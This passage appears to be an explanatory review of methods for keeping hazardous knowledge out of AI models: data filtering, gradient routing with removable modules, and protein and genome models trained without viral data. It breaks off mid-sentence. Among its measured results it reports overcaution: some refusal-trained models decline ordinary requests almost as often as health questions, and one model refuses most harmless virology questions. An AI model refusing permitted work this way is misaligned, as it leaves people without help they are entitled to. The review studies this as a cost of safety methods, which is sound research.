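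The 7,000-fold slowdown doesn't mean that the filtered model has one 7,000th of the medical knowledge, or that restoring the knowledge takes 7,000 times the effort. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) needed only 230,000 tokens of further training to bring a token-filtered model with a billion parameters back to the unfiltered model's loss on medical papers. Part of the slowdown may come from missing vocabulary. A model that has never been trained to produce the word "appendicitis" will give it almost no probability, so the loss on that word will be very high even if the model has learned some of the related ideas.

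Rathi and Radford also found that starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective, so developers can't save much trouble by filtering only the final stage. They also see an advantage in this, because a developer could train a filtered model for the public and then, with fairly little extra training, add the missing subject for approved users.

### The cost to biology

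Before testing the 1.8-billion-parameter models on exams, Rathi and Radford trained them on 122,000 practice items, mostly multiple-choice questions. This raised accuracy on held-out practice questions from 23% to 66%. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, MedMCQA and MedQA-USMLE. On MMLU, token filtering slightly lowered the biology score and had no visible effect on other sciences or on non-science subjects. Models trained with document filtering scored about as well on the retained subjects but kept more medical knowledge.

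They repeated the tests in cloze form, with models that had no practice questions, and found a similar pattern. Both sets of scores appear as charts without exact values, and MMLU has so few biology questions that a small loss could again go undetected. In a single training run, filtering very slightly reduced performance on general written requests.

Glarou and Jaggi's study suggests that the biology loss is larger than the exam scores imply. They rebuilt the experiment with their own classifiers, in models of 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters, and measured the loss on the words of the correct answer, without showing the model any options. For the largest models, loss rose by these amounts relative to an unfiltered model:

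| Method | General subjects | Biology | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 |
| Token removal | +0.12 | +1.01 | +3.04 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +0.16 | +1.13 | +4.69 |
| Document filtering with suppression | +0.16 | +0.59 | +4.09 |

An increase of 1.01 means that the model assigned each token of a correct biology answer about 2.7 times less probability on average ($e^{1.01}$). For general subjects, the token-filtered model assigned only 1.1 times less.

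Token removal reduced both medical and biology knowledge by more than twice as much as document filtering did. With both methods, the biology loss was about a third of the medical loss. At the smaller sizes this fraction ranged from 0.24 to 0.35, but the two methods were within 0.02 of each other at each size. On this evidence, the main advantage of token filtering is that it can remove more medical knowledge. The document filter already removed 99% of medical documents, and only 45% of what it removed was medical, so making it stricter would mostly have discarded text on other subjects.

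The comparison is rough in other ways too. Glarou and Jaggi trained each model only once and set the token filter well above its best-balanced threshold. Their document classifier also scored lower on its own test than Rathi and Radford's did. Answer loss can also overstate how much usable knowledge a model has lost, as Su and colleagues found after unlearning. A model can assign much less probability to a right answer than before and still rank it above three wrong ones. But the exam scores probably understate the loss, because someone who asks a biology question in ordinary conversation doesn't supply four options.

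Document filtering also did surprising damage to models' performance on biology research text. In the smallest models, it raised loss on biology abstracts 1.3 to 1.4 times as much as on the medical papers it was meant to affect.

The last row of the table is Glarou and Jaggi's method. They filter out medical documents, then interrupt pretraining every 50 steps to train the model *against* a sample of the removed text, a technique called gradient ascent. Gradient ascent is a crude unlearning method that badly damages finished models, but in small amounts during pretraining it removed more medical knowledge than the token filter and about 40% less biology knowledge. It adds about 2% to compute and needs a third to a half more memory.

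Its effect on biology depends heavily on whether ordinary training and suppression share the running averages of past weight changes that training software stores. Glarou and Jaggi normally kept separate averages for the two. When they used one set for both, the smallest model's loss on biology abstracts rose by 25.6 instead of 0.57, while general loss hardly changed.

### Refusing the right questions

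A developer who removes a subject would still like the model to decline questions about it, because otherwise the model often answers with nonsense. When Rathi and Radford asked how adults usually get botulism, the model trained with loss masking gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. A model trained with token removal described a cold as a lack of heat. On a set of common health questions, a language-model judge rated the token-filtered models' answers correct up to 20 times less often than the unfiltered model's.

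They therefore trained the 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse those health questions and to answer ordinary requests from Alpaca, a general set of instructions. They ran this training three times with different random seeds and tested the models on new questions of both kinds:

- The token-removal model refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests.
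- The loss-masking model refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model, and also left ordinary requests alone.
- The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

The last result is a serious loss of usefulness that tests of medical or biological knowledge would not reveal. The loss depends partly on how the model is trained to refuse. When Rathi and Radford trained the models to output a single refusal marker instead of a sentence, the document-filtered model refused few ordinary requests.

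They think that refusal training after token filtering teaches the model to separate words it has been trained on from words it has not, which is easier than judging what a question is about. This would also limit the method. In a further test, they trained simple classifiers on small models' activations to tell neurology papers from infectious disease papers. The classifiers did much worse on token-filtered models than on unfiltered or document-filtered ones. A token-filtered model may therefore be able to identify a question as medical but not which branch of medicine it concerns.

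That limitation matters because hazardous biology and ordinary virology share most of their vocabulary. Lee, Han and Yun (2026) argue in *Mark, Don't Erase* that a model refuses more precisely when it knows more about the hazardous subject. After they trained Qwen2.5-14B in the usual way to refuse hazardous biology questions, it also refused 97 of 166 virology questions from MMLU. They then trained it on the hazardous answers as well, behind a special marker that the provider never uses when serving the model, and it refused only 33 of the virology questions.

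To test the explanation, Lee and colleagues varied how many of those hazardous answers were correct. Models that retained more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing only hazardous questions, with a rank correlation of 0.54 over 24 runs. This is indirect evidence about filtering, because they changed the fine-tuning answers and did not filter any pretraining data. It is consistent with Rathi and Radford's classifier test. A model needs little knowledge of medicine to separate it from everyday requests, but it probably needs some knowledge of both dangerous and harmless virology to tell them apart. Lee and colleagues' method leaves all the hazardous knowledge in the weights, so it suits only developers who keep their weights private.

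### Label errors and the choice of threshold

Rathi and Radford's token classifier disagrees with its labels on 11% of tokens, and the labels themselves contain mistakes. To see how much such errors matter, they flipped some of the classifier's decisions at random and trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the result. If the classifier's accuracy is $a$ and a share $r$ of its decisions are flipped, the new error rate is

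$$1 - a(1-r) - r(1-a)$$

Flipping a tenth of the decisions of a classifier with 89% accuracy raises its error rate from 11% to about 19%. The compute slowdown on medicine fell steeply with the first few errors and then levelled off as the labels got worse, so improving accuracy helps most when a classifier is already good.

A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by setting a strict threshold, which favors recall over precision. Some harmless text still survives, and a large enough model can learn the retained subjects from it. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, as models grew, stricter filters came closer to the ideal of high loss on medical text and low loss on other text. At any given size, however, stricter filters also made the models worse at everything, so the developer needs more compute to make up for the classifier's lack of precision.

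Glarou and Jaggi chose a stricter threshold for their document filter than the one that best balanced precision and recall, because that one would have left 15% of medical documents in the training data. They think a wrongly flagged document does extra harm when the developer also trains against it.

Token filters can be trained on imprecise labels. When Rathi and Radford gave every token the label of its sentence or document, the resulting filters were only slightly less effective, though they improved less with model size. Token classifiers trained on a weaker model's labels also became more accurate than that model, which document classifiers did not. This is useful for a subject like bioweapons, where expert labels are scarce and an autoencoder may have no suitable features.

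### From medicine to bioweapons

Medicine is easier to filter than hazardous biology because it has a distinctive vocabulary. Rathi and Radford also put virology and immunology inside the forget domain, while a bioweapons filter would have to leave most of both intact. The biology they protected is further from medicine than ordinary virology is from dangerous virology, so their results can't show how much less useful a bioweapons filter would make a model to virologists.

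Hazardous text is also much rarer than medical text. Rathi and Radford's classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, while the labels in Deep Ignorance imply that a little under 1% of its web documents contained the targeted knowledge. So at the same error rates, a bioweapons filter would be far less precise than a medical one. When Chen and colleagues filtered documents about actual weapons, their model lost only a third of its above-chance accuracy, whereas Rathi and Radford's models fell close to chance on medical exams.

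A little evidence suggests that hazardous knowledge, like medical knowledge, is concentrated in certain tokens. *Bergson* (2026) presents a software library for tracing what a model learned from which data, and includes a test on the strongly filtered Deep Ignorance model. The researchers trained the model on text that was mostly hazardous biology papers, and estimated how much each token improved its answers to the WMDP biology questions. Retraining without the most influential 10% of tokens raised the loss on those questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they dropped a random 10%. The tokens clearly differ in importance, but 0.062 is a small change, and the test did not measure the effect on the model's knowledge of ordinary biology.

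Larger models usually train on more data, so even a filter that misses few medical tokens can let many through. At the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a 1.8-billion-parameter model trains on about 36 billion tokens. If a tenth of them were medical, the unfiltered model would see 3.6 billion medical tokens. If a much larger model trained on 15 trillion tokens of the same mixture, with a filter that missed only 1% of the medical ones, it would still see 15 billion medical tokens, about four times as many as the small model saw without a filter. FineWeb-Edu is also narrower than a commercial collection of books, papers and code, where the same fact may appear in forms that the classifier was not trained on.

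Rathi and Radford accept that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses or from documents it looks up while answering. They call for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters. Glarou and Jaggi likewise say their results for medicine do not establish that the trends hold for hazardous knowledge or larger models.

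## Models trained with removable modules

Filtering discards text, so no user benefits from the harmless text it removes by mistake. Gradient routing keeps all the text in training and controls which weights learn from it. Hazardous text can update only a designated part of the network, which the developer deletes or switches off after training. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, gradient routing removed about as much knowledge as filtering did but reduced general ability slightly more. A developer can also switch a subject back on for vetted users.

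### Gradient routing

After each batch of text, the training software computes a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each weight that would improve the model's predictions of that text. Normally, the software then updates all the weights. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed multiplying the gradient by a mask that depends on the text. A weight with a mask of 0 still contributes to predicting the text but does not change in response to it.

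In one test, researchers trained a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories and tried to remove its knowledge of stories that mention forests or trees, a fifth of the total. They added neurons to the model, steered learning from those stories into them, deleted them after training, and briefly retrained the model on other stories to repair the damage. When some of the forest stories were unlabeled, this method removed more of the knowledge than data filtering did. It also made the model worse at the other stories, and the loss grew with the amount of text steered into the added neurons.

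Cloud and colleagues explain the advantage by an effect they call absorption. Suppose the designated part has already learned about viruses from labelled papers. When an unlabelled virology paper appears in training, that part helps predict it, which reduces the prediction error and leaves the rest of the network less to learn. In another experiment, they routed only the word "California" to a single number in the model's activations. That number also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, which they had not routed.

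Because of absorption, gradient routing could preserve more capability than filtering when labels are wrong. A developer has to make a filter stricter to catch the hazardous text it misses, and a stricter filter also removes more harmless text. With routing, the developer could label only the clear cases and rely on absorption for the rest. But absorption can also affect harmless knowledge. If the virology part of the model helps to predict an immunology paper, some of the immunology may end up in that part too, and be lost when the developer deletes the part.

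In an early test on real biology, Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 700 million parameters and routed 20 common tokens, including "virus" and "vaccine" but also "cell" and "gene". Deleting the designated region greatly raised the loss, by 1.69 on hazardous biology papers and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. Brief retraining on web text and two hazardous papers reduced these increases to 0.18 on the hazardous papers and 0.03 on web text. They concede that removing a capability may unavoidably harm others that overlap with it, and claim only that routing plausibly offers a better tradeoff.

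### SGTM's masking rules

Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version called SGTM (Selective Gradient Masking). Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, whose units process each token separately. In their Wikipedia model, SGTM reserved 1 of the 32 heads and 64 of the 4,096 units in every layer for the forget domain. The training rule depends on the label:

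| Text | Weights used to predict it | Weights that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled hazardous | All | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled harmless | All except the reserved weights | All except the reserved weights |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

The rule for harmless text trains the model to work without the reserved weights, which the developer sets to zero at the end of training. The rule for unlabelled text allows the reserved weights to absorb hazardous knowledge from that text.

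To measure absorption, Shilov and colleagues trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the models' ability in Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. A filter using the same labels would have left all of those tokens in the training data. After they deleted the module, a model with 64 million parameters performed about as well in Spanish as an ordinary model would after training on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. This share fell as model size rose from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

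However, the SGTM model was worse at English. With only 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, it finished training with about the same English loss as a filtered model 80% of the way through training. When Shilov and colleagues varied the rates of both kinds of labelling error, SGTM did worse than filtering on English over most of the range, although the gap narrowed as the labels got worse. So for a given set of labels, routing usually removes more of the targeted knowledge than filtering but also reduces general capability more. It preserves more capability only if the alternative is a stricter filter. English and Spanish are also much easier to separate than ordinary and dangerous virology.

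### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

The 254-million-parameter Wikipedia experiment allows that comparison, because Shilov and colleagues trained an SGTM model alongside the two filtered ones. The weak filter removed the articles that Wikipedia's own topic classifier had labelled as biology, and the strict filter removed the three adjacent subjects as well. For SGTM, they treated the biology articles as hazardous and a random tenth of the others as harmless, and left the rest unlabelled. These are the compute penalties, with a negative number meaning a gain:

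| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | Culture, geography and history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

SGTM did better than the strict filter on both counts, removing more biology with a little over half the penalty on the adjacent subjects.

SGTM compares less favourably with the weak filter. It raised the penalty on biology by only four points but more than quintupled the penalty on adjacent subjects. Absorption probably caused the difference. Medicine articles were mostly unlabelled, so the reserved weights could learn from them, and that knowledge was lost when those weights were deleted. Some of it was biology that the labels had missed, but some was presumably ordinary medicine. Missing biology articles can't explain the difference, because neither model's permanent weights learned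 from the articles labelled as biology.

Shilov and colleagues put SGTM's slowdown on general subjects, relative to ordinary training, at 5% in some parts of their paper and 6% in others. The filtered models gained on these subjects, so SGTM was about 14% behind the weak filter in compute terms (0.95 / 1.10 = 0.86). Whether SGTM is worth the extra compute depends on how much the last few points of removal matter. Shilov and colleagues argue that they could matter a great deal in large commercial models, which can learn from the few examples that escape a filter.

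SGTM masks the gradients of the weights, and it reduced the model's other capabilities much less than the 2024 method did. The 2024 method masked the gradients of the activations, which disturbed learning elsewhere in the network. On Wikipedia, the model trained with the older method finished at about the level the weakly filtered model had reached a fifth of the way through training. When Shilov and colleagues repeated the comparison with military articles as the forget domain, SGTM again removed more military knowledge than either filter at any given loss on other subjects.

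### GRAM and separate modules for each subject

SGTM produces one removable part. In July 2026, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues at the technology company AE Studio, working with Anthropic, published a method that produces several. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* calls it GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). GRAM keeps each layer's main feed-forward block, called the core, and adds a small extra block for each hazardous subject. The combined output is

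$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $h_{\text{in}}$ is the input, $E_1$ is the core, and $E_2$ to $E_N$ are the modules. The switch $m_i$ is 1 when a block is on and 0 when it is off, and the core is always on.

On text from a hazardous subject, the core and that subject's module make the prediction together. The module always learns from the text, while the core learns with a fixed probability (one half in the main experiment). On general text, the core always learns, and a randomly chosen module is also active one time in five, so that the core learns to work with or without modules.

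The probability that the core learns from hazardous text controls the tradeoff between removal and general ability. In a small model trained on children's stories, raising this probability from 0 to 1 improved the compute ratio on general stories from 0.90 to 0.97. It also raised the ratio on the removed topics from 0.69 to 0.89, so removing the modules eliminated much less knowledge of those topics.

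For the main experiment, the researchers trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and general scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and programs in Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for specialised code. They compared GRAM with three other methods:

- Filtering trained five separate models, one on general text alone and four with one subject added.
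- LoRA trained a model on general text, froze it, and then trained a small removable set of extra weights for each subject.
- MaxEnt, an unlearning method, trained a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the next token in hazardous text.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* gives these average compute ratios over the five versions that each method produced:

| Method | General text | Retained subjects | Removed subjects |
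|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 |
| LoRA | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| MaxEnt | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 |

GRAM and LoRA nearly matched data filtering on general text and on knowledge removal. MaxEnt appeared to remove the most knowledge, but a little further training restored most of it. Its score on general text is also less certain, with a margin of ±0.17, compared with about ±0.05 for the others.

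GRAM's lead over filtering on retained subjects may not be a real advantage. The researchers sampled the subject text three or four times as often for GRAM, to compensate for a weakness in how they combined its updates. They also think training on all four subjects at once helped with each.

An earlier abstract of *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* described the method as better than LoRA at preserving capabilities, but the final results show the two about equal in this test.

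### Cybersecurity and the missing measurement of adjacent knowledge

The average for removed subjects hides large differences between them. These are the compute ratios with the virology module on and the other three off:

| Subject | Module | GRAM | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| General text | Core only | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Virology | On | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Cybersecurity | Off | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Nuclear physics | Off | 0.65 | 0.60 |
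| Lisp | Off | 0.07 | 0.10 |

Without its cybersecurity module, the model still predicted security papers as well as an ordinary model that had completed 76% of its training. Much of GRAM's apparent success comes from Lisp. Its average for the three removed subjects is 0.49, but this rises to 0.71 when Lisp is excluded. Filtering had similar overall averages, so the modules are probably not the cause of the weak removal.

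One likely reason is that the general text still taught the model these subjects. The researchers took Lisp out of the general code but don't describe any similar cleaning of the web text. That text came from the same collection in which Rathi and Radford classed 18% of documents as medical. The removed cybersecurity text was only research papers on security, cryptography, networks and operating systems, and the model could have learned much of their content elsewhere. The loss on general text may therefore be small partly because the method removed little.

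The paper also gives a single score for general text, 83% of which was web pages. It has no separate score for medicine, immunology or ordinary programming, so it can't show whether GRAM harms knowledge closely related to the removed subjects. In the SGTM experiment, the penalty was 38% on adjacent subjects and only about 5% on general ones, and the published GRAM results would not reveal a similar gap.

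The modules also cover broad subjects. The virology module was trained on virology papers in general, not just dangerous ones, so switching it off removes much of the knowledge an ordinary virologist would want. A developer could train a narrower module, but would need labels that separate dangerous virology from the rest.

### Results from 50 million to 5 billion parameters

The researchers repeated the comparison at seven sizes, increasing the training text in proportion to the model. In this series, virology stayed on and the other three subjects were off. Four of the sizes show the trend in the compute ratios:

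| Parameters | General: filtering | General: GRAM | General: LoRA | Removed: filtering | Removed: GRAM | Removed: LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 200 million | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| 800 million | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| 5 billion | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.41 |

Removal became more effective as models got larger for all three methods, and the loss on general text did not grow. The researchers suggest that small models mostly learn how language works, which they can pick up from any text, while larger ones learn more about specific subjects. The series gives only the average over the removed subjects, so it doesn't show whether cybersecurity followed the trend.

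Training with GRAM seems to reduce general performance slightly. Anthropic writes in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that removal did not degrade general performance, which is fair if "removal" means deleting a module. But GRAM scored below both the ordinary model and the filtered one on general text at all seven sizes, trailing the filtered model by 0.01 to 0.03. The exact gap is uncertain at the two largest sizes because the researchers trained only one model of each kind. GRAM's score of 1.51 on retained virology at 5 billion parameters is a known anomaly, which they attribute to a change in the training procedure at that size.

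*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* warns that larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms, even though the compute ratio falls with size. The 5-billion-parameter GRAM model matched an ordinary model of its size that had completed 42% of training, and 42% of that run is more than 4,000 times the compute of the whole 50-million-parameter run. The falling ratio shows that removal has a greater relative effect in larger models, but a developer can't use it to determine whether a large model has fallen below a dangerous level of knowledge.

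### Missing labels

The clearest case for GRAM over filtering comes from an experiment in which the researchers removed half of the labels. With filtering and LoRA, they treated the unlabelled text as general text. With GRAM, they trained the core and all four modules on it together. These are the compute ratios for models with 400 million parameters and all four subjects removed:

| Method | General text | Removed subjects |
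|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| LoRA | 0.99 | 0.85 |

The filtered model learned most of the knowledge it was supposed to lack because half the hazardous text was left in its training data. GRAM removed far more and lost about three points on general text. The researchers think absorption is responsible but have not tested that directly. To match GRAM's removal, a developer using filtering would need better labels or a much stricter filter. A stricter filter could easily lower scores on adjacent subjects by more than three points, but nobody has compared one with GRAM on these data.

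The missing labels were also chosen at random, which probably makes GRAM's results look better than they would with a real classifier, whose mistakes cluster in borderline text. If a classifier consistently misses one kind of hazardous document, the module gets no labelled examples of that kind and may not absorb it. Roland and colleagues list such errors as a subject for future research.

### Restoring a subject for vetted users

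A developer who uses data filtering has to train a model five times to offer five versions of it. GRAM produced its five versions in one run, with about the same compute as training an ordinary model. Each of the four modules can be on or off, so that run gives 16 possible combinations. Anthropic suggests that a vetted biosecurity laboratory could get the model with advanced virology, while other customers get it without.

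Removable modules change who loses capability. Under filtering, everyone loses the removed subject, and the people who work in it lose the most. With a virology module, a vetted virologist would have almost the full ability of an ordinary model, at 0.99 on virology and 0.96 on general text. People who need the subject but can't pass the vetting or never apply, such as students or a security engineer at a small company, would still lose it. Everyone would lose a few percent on general text because of GRAM.

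Labelling mistakes would also do less harm. If a classifier wrongly marks an immunology paper as hazardous, a filtered model never learns from it. A GRAM model still learns from it, but stores most of what it learns in a module that vetted users can switch on. This benefit disappears if the developer publishes the weights, because the modules would have to be deleted first, and everyone who downloaded the model would lose much the same knowledge as under filtering.

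Vetted users with access to every subject may also get a model that is worse at everything else. With all four modules on, GRAM's compute ratio on general text fell slightly, from 0.96 to 0.90, while LoRA's fell much further, from 0.95 to 0.76. LoRA's score on virology also fell, from 0.95 to 0.78. LoRA therefore looks suitable for users who need one subject at a time, while GRAM works better when modules are combined. The researchers never trained GRAM with all the modules on in this experiment, and they do not know why its modules combine more successfully.

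Isolating a subject too strictly can severely weaken the model that vetted users get. Before deletion, the standard SGTM model had a compute penalty of 85% on biology, so restoring the reserved weights would give a biologist very little. Shilov and colleagues then reserved more units and let biology text update some of the shared weights. Before deletion, this version had a penalty of 30% on biology and 3% on adjacent subjects, and a slight gain on general ones. But it removed biology less completely, with a penalty of 88% after deletion, compared with 99% for the standard version.

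None of this work shows how the modules would behave in a finished chat model. The researchers measured only how well the models predicted text, and *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* leaves open whether instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests, would strengthen or weaken the separation between core and modules. If the core learned a module's subject from the fine-tuning examples, deleting the module would no longer remove that knowledge. The core could also come to depend on the modules, in which case deleting them could damage ordinary answers. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its Claude models and says it may never do so.

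A more capable model might also work out the missing knowledge from what remains, or from papers that a user supplies. According to a reply on the forum where Roland and colleagues cross-posted their work, removal would still help because the user would first have to supply a great deal of virology, and the developer could watch for that. The developer could do so only while running the model itself. It would also have to monitor virologists who supply the same papers for ordinary research, and false alarms would hinder some of their work.

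## Protein and genome models trained without viral data

Filtering is easier to study in models of proteins than in models of text, because protein databases record which organism each sequence comes from. Researchers can therefore remove viral proteins without training a classifier to find them. In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues, a team mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, did this for models of up to 3 billion parameters. The filtered models became worse at predicting viral proteins but stayed about as good, on average, at predicting other proteins. However, the filter removed harmless viruses as well as dangerous ones, so much of the lost usefulness to virologists counts as successful removal in the results.

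### What a protein language model predicts

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, with a different letter for each of the 20 standard kinds. ESM-2, the family of models that Maiwald and colleagues rebuilt, learns by predicting hidden letters from the rest of the string. To do this well, a model has to learn which amino acids can occur together, which depends on the protein's shape and function.

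The study measured three abilities:

- In masked prediction, the model predicts each hidden amino acid in turn, and the score is its average loss.
- In mutation-effect prediction, the model ranks mutations by how well the protein should tolerate them, and the score is the rank correlation with laboratory measurements.
- In long-range contact prediction, a simple classifier uses the model's attention patterns to work out which amino acids touch in the folded protein, although at least 24 positions separate them along the chain.

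The mutation task needs no extra training. If a mutation replaces amino acid $a$ with $b$ at position $i$, its score is

$$s = \log p(b \mid x^{(i)}) - \log p(a \mid x^{(i)})$$

where $x^{(i)}$ is the protein with position $i$ hidden. A very negative score means that the model finds the new amino acid much less plausible than the original, which usually suggests a harmful mutation.

### The exclusion tiers

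The full training set had about 49.5 million proteins. Maiwald and colleagues made four filtered versions, each removing everything that the narrower ones did:

| Tier | What the filter removes | Proteins removed | Share of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| 2 | Virus families that infect any eukaryote (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus) | 130,503 | 0.26% |
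| 1 | All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| 0 | All viruses, plus proteins that closely resemble viral ones | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

They trained models with 8 million, 35 million, 150 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters, each on about 315 billion tokens, so the filtered models got as much training as the unfiltered ones. At 3 billion parameters, their budget allowed only the unfiltered, tier-0 and tier-1 versions.

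The boundary between hazardous and harmless data is much clearer here than in text, but still coarse. Tiers 2 and 3 filter by viral family, so if one member of a family infects humans, tier 3 removes its harmless relatives too. Tier 0 is broader still, and more than 80% of the proteins it removes come from organisms other than viruses. These probably include enzymes that viruses share with their hosts, and proteins encoded by remnants of old viruses in bacterial and animal DNA.

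### Losses on viral and other proteins

These are the changes on viral proteins after tier-1 filtering, relative to an unfiltered model of the same size:

| Parameters | Rise in loss | Change in mutation-effect correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 |

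A rise in loss of 0.173 nats (the unit when loss is calculated with natural logarithms) corresponds to a 19% increase in perplexity. With tier 0, loss rose by about 0.26 nats and perplexity by 30%. The drop in mutation-effect correlation was statistically clear only in the two largest models. Contact prediction on viral proteins also got worse, by 1.6 percentage points in the model with 150 million parameters and 2.8 in the model with 3 billion.

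The gap grew with model size because the unfiltered models improved faster. Between the smallest and largest models, the unfiltered version gained 0.196 in correlation on viral mutations and the filtered version gained 0.071, or 36% as much. On non-viral mutations, the two gained almost exactly the same amount. Language models filtered to remove medical content showed a similar trend with size in Rathi and Radford's experiments.

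On non-viral proteins, the filtered model's loss stayed within 0.008 nats of the unfiltered model's at every size, a change in perplexity of less than 1%. The mutation-effect correlation changed by less than 0.009. Contact prediction improved at three sizes, including by 0.73 percentage points at 650 million parameters and 0.60 at 3 billion.

Those improvements may be due to chance. At 650 million parameters, the change in non-viral contact prediction ranged from −0.57 to +0.73 points across tiers, and Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once. Their significance tests show that a difference holds across many proteins, but not that it would recur in a second training run.

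The non-viral average could also hide a loss on the non-viral proteins that resemble viral ones, much as an MMLU average hides a loss in virology. These proteins make up about 4% of the non-viral data and are the only difference between tiers 0 and 1. On a large validation set, the 650-million-parameter tier-0 model finished 0.002 nats worse than the unfiltered model on non-viral proteins, while the tier-1 model was 0.001 to 0.003 better. If the whole gap between the tier-0 and tier-1 models came from the virus-like proteins, the loss on those proteins rose by roughly 0.1 nats, about as much as tier 1 raised the loss on viral proteins. The gap could also be noise, since each model was trained only once. The study reports no separate score for the virus-like proteins, although they are the closest thing it has to adjacent knowledge.

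Longer training would probably widen the gap on viral proteins. At 650 million parameters, the tier-0 model's extra loss on viral proteins grew from 0.058 nats after 25,000 training steps to 0.147 after 150,000. The extra loss on non-viral proteins stayed below 0.006 nats throughout. The runs stopped at 150,000 steps, while the original ESM-2 models were trained for 500,000.

### Why one virus family dominates the average

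Most of the measured damage fell on Retroviridae, the family that includes HIV. In the 3-billion-parameter tier-1 model, this family accounted for about 77.5% of the total rise in loss among families with at least 20 test proteins, but only 926 of the 5,161 viral test proteins. This implies that loss rose by about 0.75 nats on retroviral proteins and 0.05 on the rest, so the average rise of 0.173 is not typical of either group. These rises correspond to perplexity roughly doubling on retroviral proteins and increasing by about 5% on the others.

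Mutation effects were similarly uneven:

| Virus family | Laboratory datasets | Change in correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Retroviridae (HIV) | 6 | −0.342 |
| Flaviviridae (dengue, Zika) | 3 | −0.294 |
| Orthomyxoviridae (influenza) | 9 | −0.018 |
| Siphoviridae (viruses of bacteria) | 5 | −0.010 |
| All viral datasets | 31 | −0.124 |

Only the retroviral loss is statistically reliable, since three datasets are too few to show even whether performance on Flaviviridae rose or fell. Without the six retroviral datasets, the average loss would be about 0.07. A benchmark with more influenza datasets and fewer HIV ones would have made the same filter appear to do almost no harm to virologists' work and provide almost no protection against misuse.

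Filtering probably worsened predictions more for retroviruses because the unfiltered model predicted them much better than any other family. Across families, filtering tended to do the most damage where the large unfiltered models had predicted best. The unfiltered models had learned little about influenza A, and tier-1 filtering raised the loss on it by only 0.008 nats at 650 million parameters.

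This weakens the case that filtering out viral data generally does little harm to a model's capabilities. Maiwald and colleagues acknowledge that ESM-2 is weaker on viral proteins than other protein models. A model that performed as well on influenza as ESM-2 does on HIV would presumably lose much more from the same filter, making it less useful to people studying influenza.

At 650 million parameters, the narrow tier 3 filter raised viral loss by 0.102 nats, compared with 0.161 for tier 0, which removed 42 times as many proteins. Tiers 2 and 3 mostly worsened performance on the virus families they removed and had little effect on those left in the data. A developer worried about one family could therefore remove it and keep most of the model's performance on other viruses.

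### ESM3-open and Evo 2

Developers have already released biological models trained without viral data. ESM3-open, a 1.4-billion-parameter protein model from EvolutionaryScale, can design proteins as well as assess them. Its training data excluded sequences unique to viruses, as well as viral and non-viral sequences from the US government's list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. According to EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, the company also filtered potentially harmful keywords from the part of the model that describes what a protein does.

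According to Maiwald and colleagues, the developers' own tests showed a substantial loss in predicting viral mutations and little loss on other proteins, which agrees with the ESM-2 results. The toxin exclusions could also affect harmless work, because researchers study toxins to develop antidotes and use some as medicines. A test that only divides proteins into viral and non-viral would hide any such loss by averaging toxins with other non-viral proteins.

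Evo 2 is a DNA model that predicts the next nucleotide, one of the four letters of the genetic code. Its developers trained it on 9.3 trillion nucleotides. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025) explains that they excluded pathogens of humans and other complex organisms but kept the genomes of bacteriophages (phages), the viruses that infect bacteria. NVIDIA, which helped build the model, describes the exclusion as covering all viruses of eukaryotes, which include crops and livestock as well as people.

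Evo 2 does very badly on the excluded viruses:

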